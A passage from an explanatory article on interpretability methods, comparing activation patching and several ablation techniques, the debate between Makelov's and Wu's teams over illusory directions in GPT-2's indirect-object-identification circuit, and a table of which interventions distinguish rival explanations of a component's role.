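Their main technical objection is that the test rejects the direction that carries the signal in the three-value network. The third hidden value has a disconnected part too, because some combinations of the second and third values cancel in the output. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this remainder moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, rather than to 5.

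That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Rescaling the remainder to length 1, as the patching formula requires, moves the output all the way to 5. But the connected part of the illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, and without rescaling it gives 2.6, which is better than the genuine direction's result. The test therefore fails to identify the right direction in this network, with or without rescaling. The problem is less severe in GPT-2, where the connected part of the MLP's activation space has 768 dimensions instead of one. The whole-activation patch doesn't rely on the decomposition at all.

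Wu and colleagues also argue that the MLP direction barely worked, because patching it made the model choose the other name only 4.2% of the time. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that the logit difference can halve without changing any answer, for instance when the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to a signal, so one that accounts for half of the logit difference matters even if it can't change the answer alone. The logit difference seems the better measure for locating part of a mechanism, but a rate of 4.2% is very weak evidence that a direction controls the model's choice.

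The illusory directions were more effective on factual recall, where they often changed the answer. But in that task, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to make the model return the source prompt's answer, and that it probably wouldn't work for other facts.

The two teams agree about where the position signal is. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they reached about 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8, 48% in that layer's attention output and 4% in its MLP. They disagree mostly about what an explanation is for. A direction that lets someone change the output may be useful for control even if the model doesn't normally use it. But the whole-activation result is good evidence that the MLP direction is the wrong place to look for an explanation of how GPT-2 solves IOI.

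### What a paired ablation would add

A natural check on a successful patch is to ablate the same direction and see whether the behaviour suffers. In the three-value network this check would fail to expose the illusion. Take an input of 1, a source input of 5 and an average input of 3:

| What is overwritten | Output with values from 5 | Output with mean values |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
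| Third value (the normal route) | 5 | 3 |
| Illusory direction | 5 | 3 |
| First and second values together | 1 | 1 |

Patching and mean ablation give the same misleading result for the illusory direction. Mean ablation of a direction uses the same formula as patching it, with the average activation in place of a′, so it also activates the dormant pathway.

The useful ablation is in the last row, which overwrites both values that make up the direction. The output doesn't change, so the network can't be relying on them as a pair. Overwriting the third value alone does change the output. In GPT-2, patching the whole MLP activation serves the same purpose as the ablation in the last row.

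This pairing still leaves one rival explanation. The first two values might contain signals that cancel, one adding x to the output and the other subtracting it, so that the network computes x − x + x. Patching the illusory direction would then replace only the first x, and the output would be 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. Overwriting both values would replace both signals, which would still cancel.

"A dormant pathway" and "two cancelling signals" describe the same three numbers in different coordinates. Both descriptions predict the same output for every intervention on the hidden values, so experiments on that layer cannot distinguish them. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge the alternative but prefer the dormant pathway on other grounds. They think exact cancellation is unlikely to be common, and the result with random weights suggests that linear algebra alone produces such directions. They also think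 components such as heads and MLP blocks are natural units, so an explanation shouldn't mix their activations freely. These arguments are reasonable, but they concern which description is more plausible, and agreement between ablation methods neither supports nor weakens them.

### Four rivals and five interventions

A researcher can apply the same reasoning to any target, whether a component or a direction inside one, to find out what it does. The table gives the result to expect under each of four explanations. "Damage" means that the clean run gets worse, and "restores" means that the corrupt run gets better.

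| The target... | Zero | Mean | Resample | Noising | Denoising | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| supplies a constant signal | Damage | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | The signal is far from zero and the same on all prompts used, including the corrupt ones |
| supplies an input-specific signal | Damage | Damage | Damage | Damage | Restores | The corrupt prompt changes the signal, nothing else supplies it, and restoring it is enough |
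| supplies an input-specific signal that has a backup | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Restores | The backup is sufficient, the target has little constant output, and replacements remove the signal without inserting a competing one |
| opens a dormant pathway | Damage | Damage | Damage | Damage | Restores | The target is a direction that mixes a disconnected part with a dormant one |

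The columns for mean ablation, resampling and noising are identical, so finding that all three agree is no more help in choosing among these four explanations than running one of them. Only zero ablation detects the constant signal, and only denoising clearly detects the signal that has a backup.

Under the table's assumptions, zero ablation and denoising together would distinguish the first three rows from one another and from a target that does nothing. But a real component can have both a large constant output and a signal with a backup. Zero ablation would then damage the behaviour and denoising would restore it, just as for an input-specific signal with no backup. Adding mean ablation would distinguish these two cases.

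Yavuz's capital-city neurons match the first row on the three methods used. Neurons that combined a constant signal with question-specific information available elsewhere would also match it. Denoising could distinguish the two explanations, but the second is already unlikely because the neurons' recorded activations hardly vary between questions.

#### The rivals that remain tied

The second and fourth rows are the same in every column. If the target is a direction, all five methods can agree that it carries an input-specific signal when it actually opens a dormant pathway. Three other kinds of evidence could help:

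- Overwriting the whole component. If this has little effect while overwriting one direction has a large one, the model probably doesn't use that direction normally.
- Recording the connected part of the direction on ordinary prompts. A genuine signal should vary there. In the MLP block, the disconnected part distinguished the two name orders much better than the connected part did.
- Tracing what writes and reads the direction. Makelov and colleagues found that the S-Inhibition Heads write to their residual-stream direction. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most affects the Name Movers' attention, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

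They recommend looking for directions in the residual stream, because everything passed on at a token position has to go through it, including any signal that bypasses the MLP block at that depth.

The table leaves out perfectly dormant backup components. Until someone removed the primary component, they would show "no effect" in every column, just like irrelevant components.

The second row also covers many explanations, because "input-specific" leaves open which information the target carries. Telling them apart requires different prompts, like the ones that separated the name signal from the position signal in the IOI circuit.
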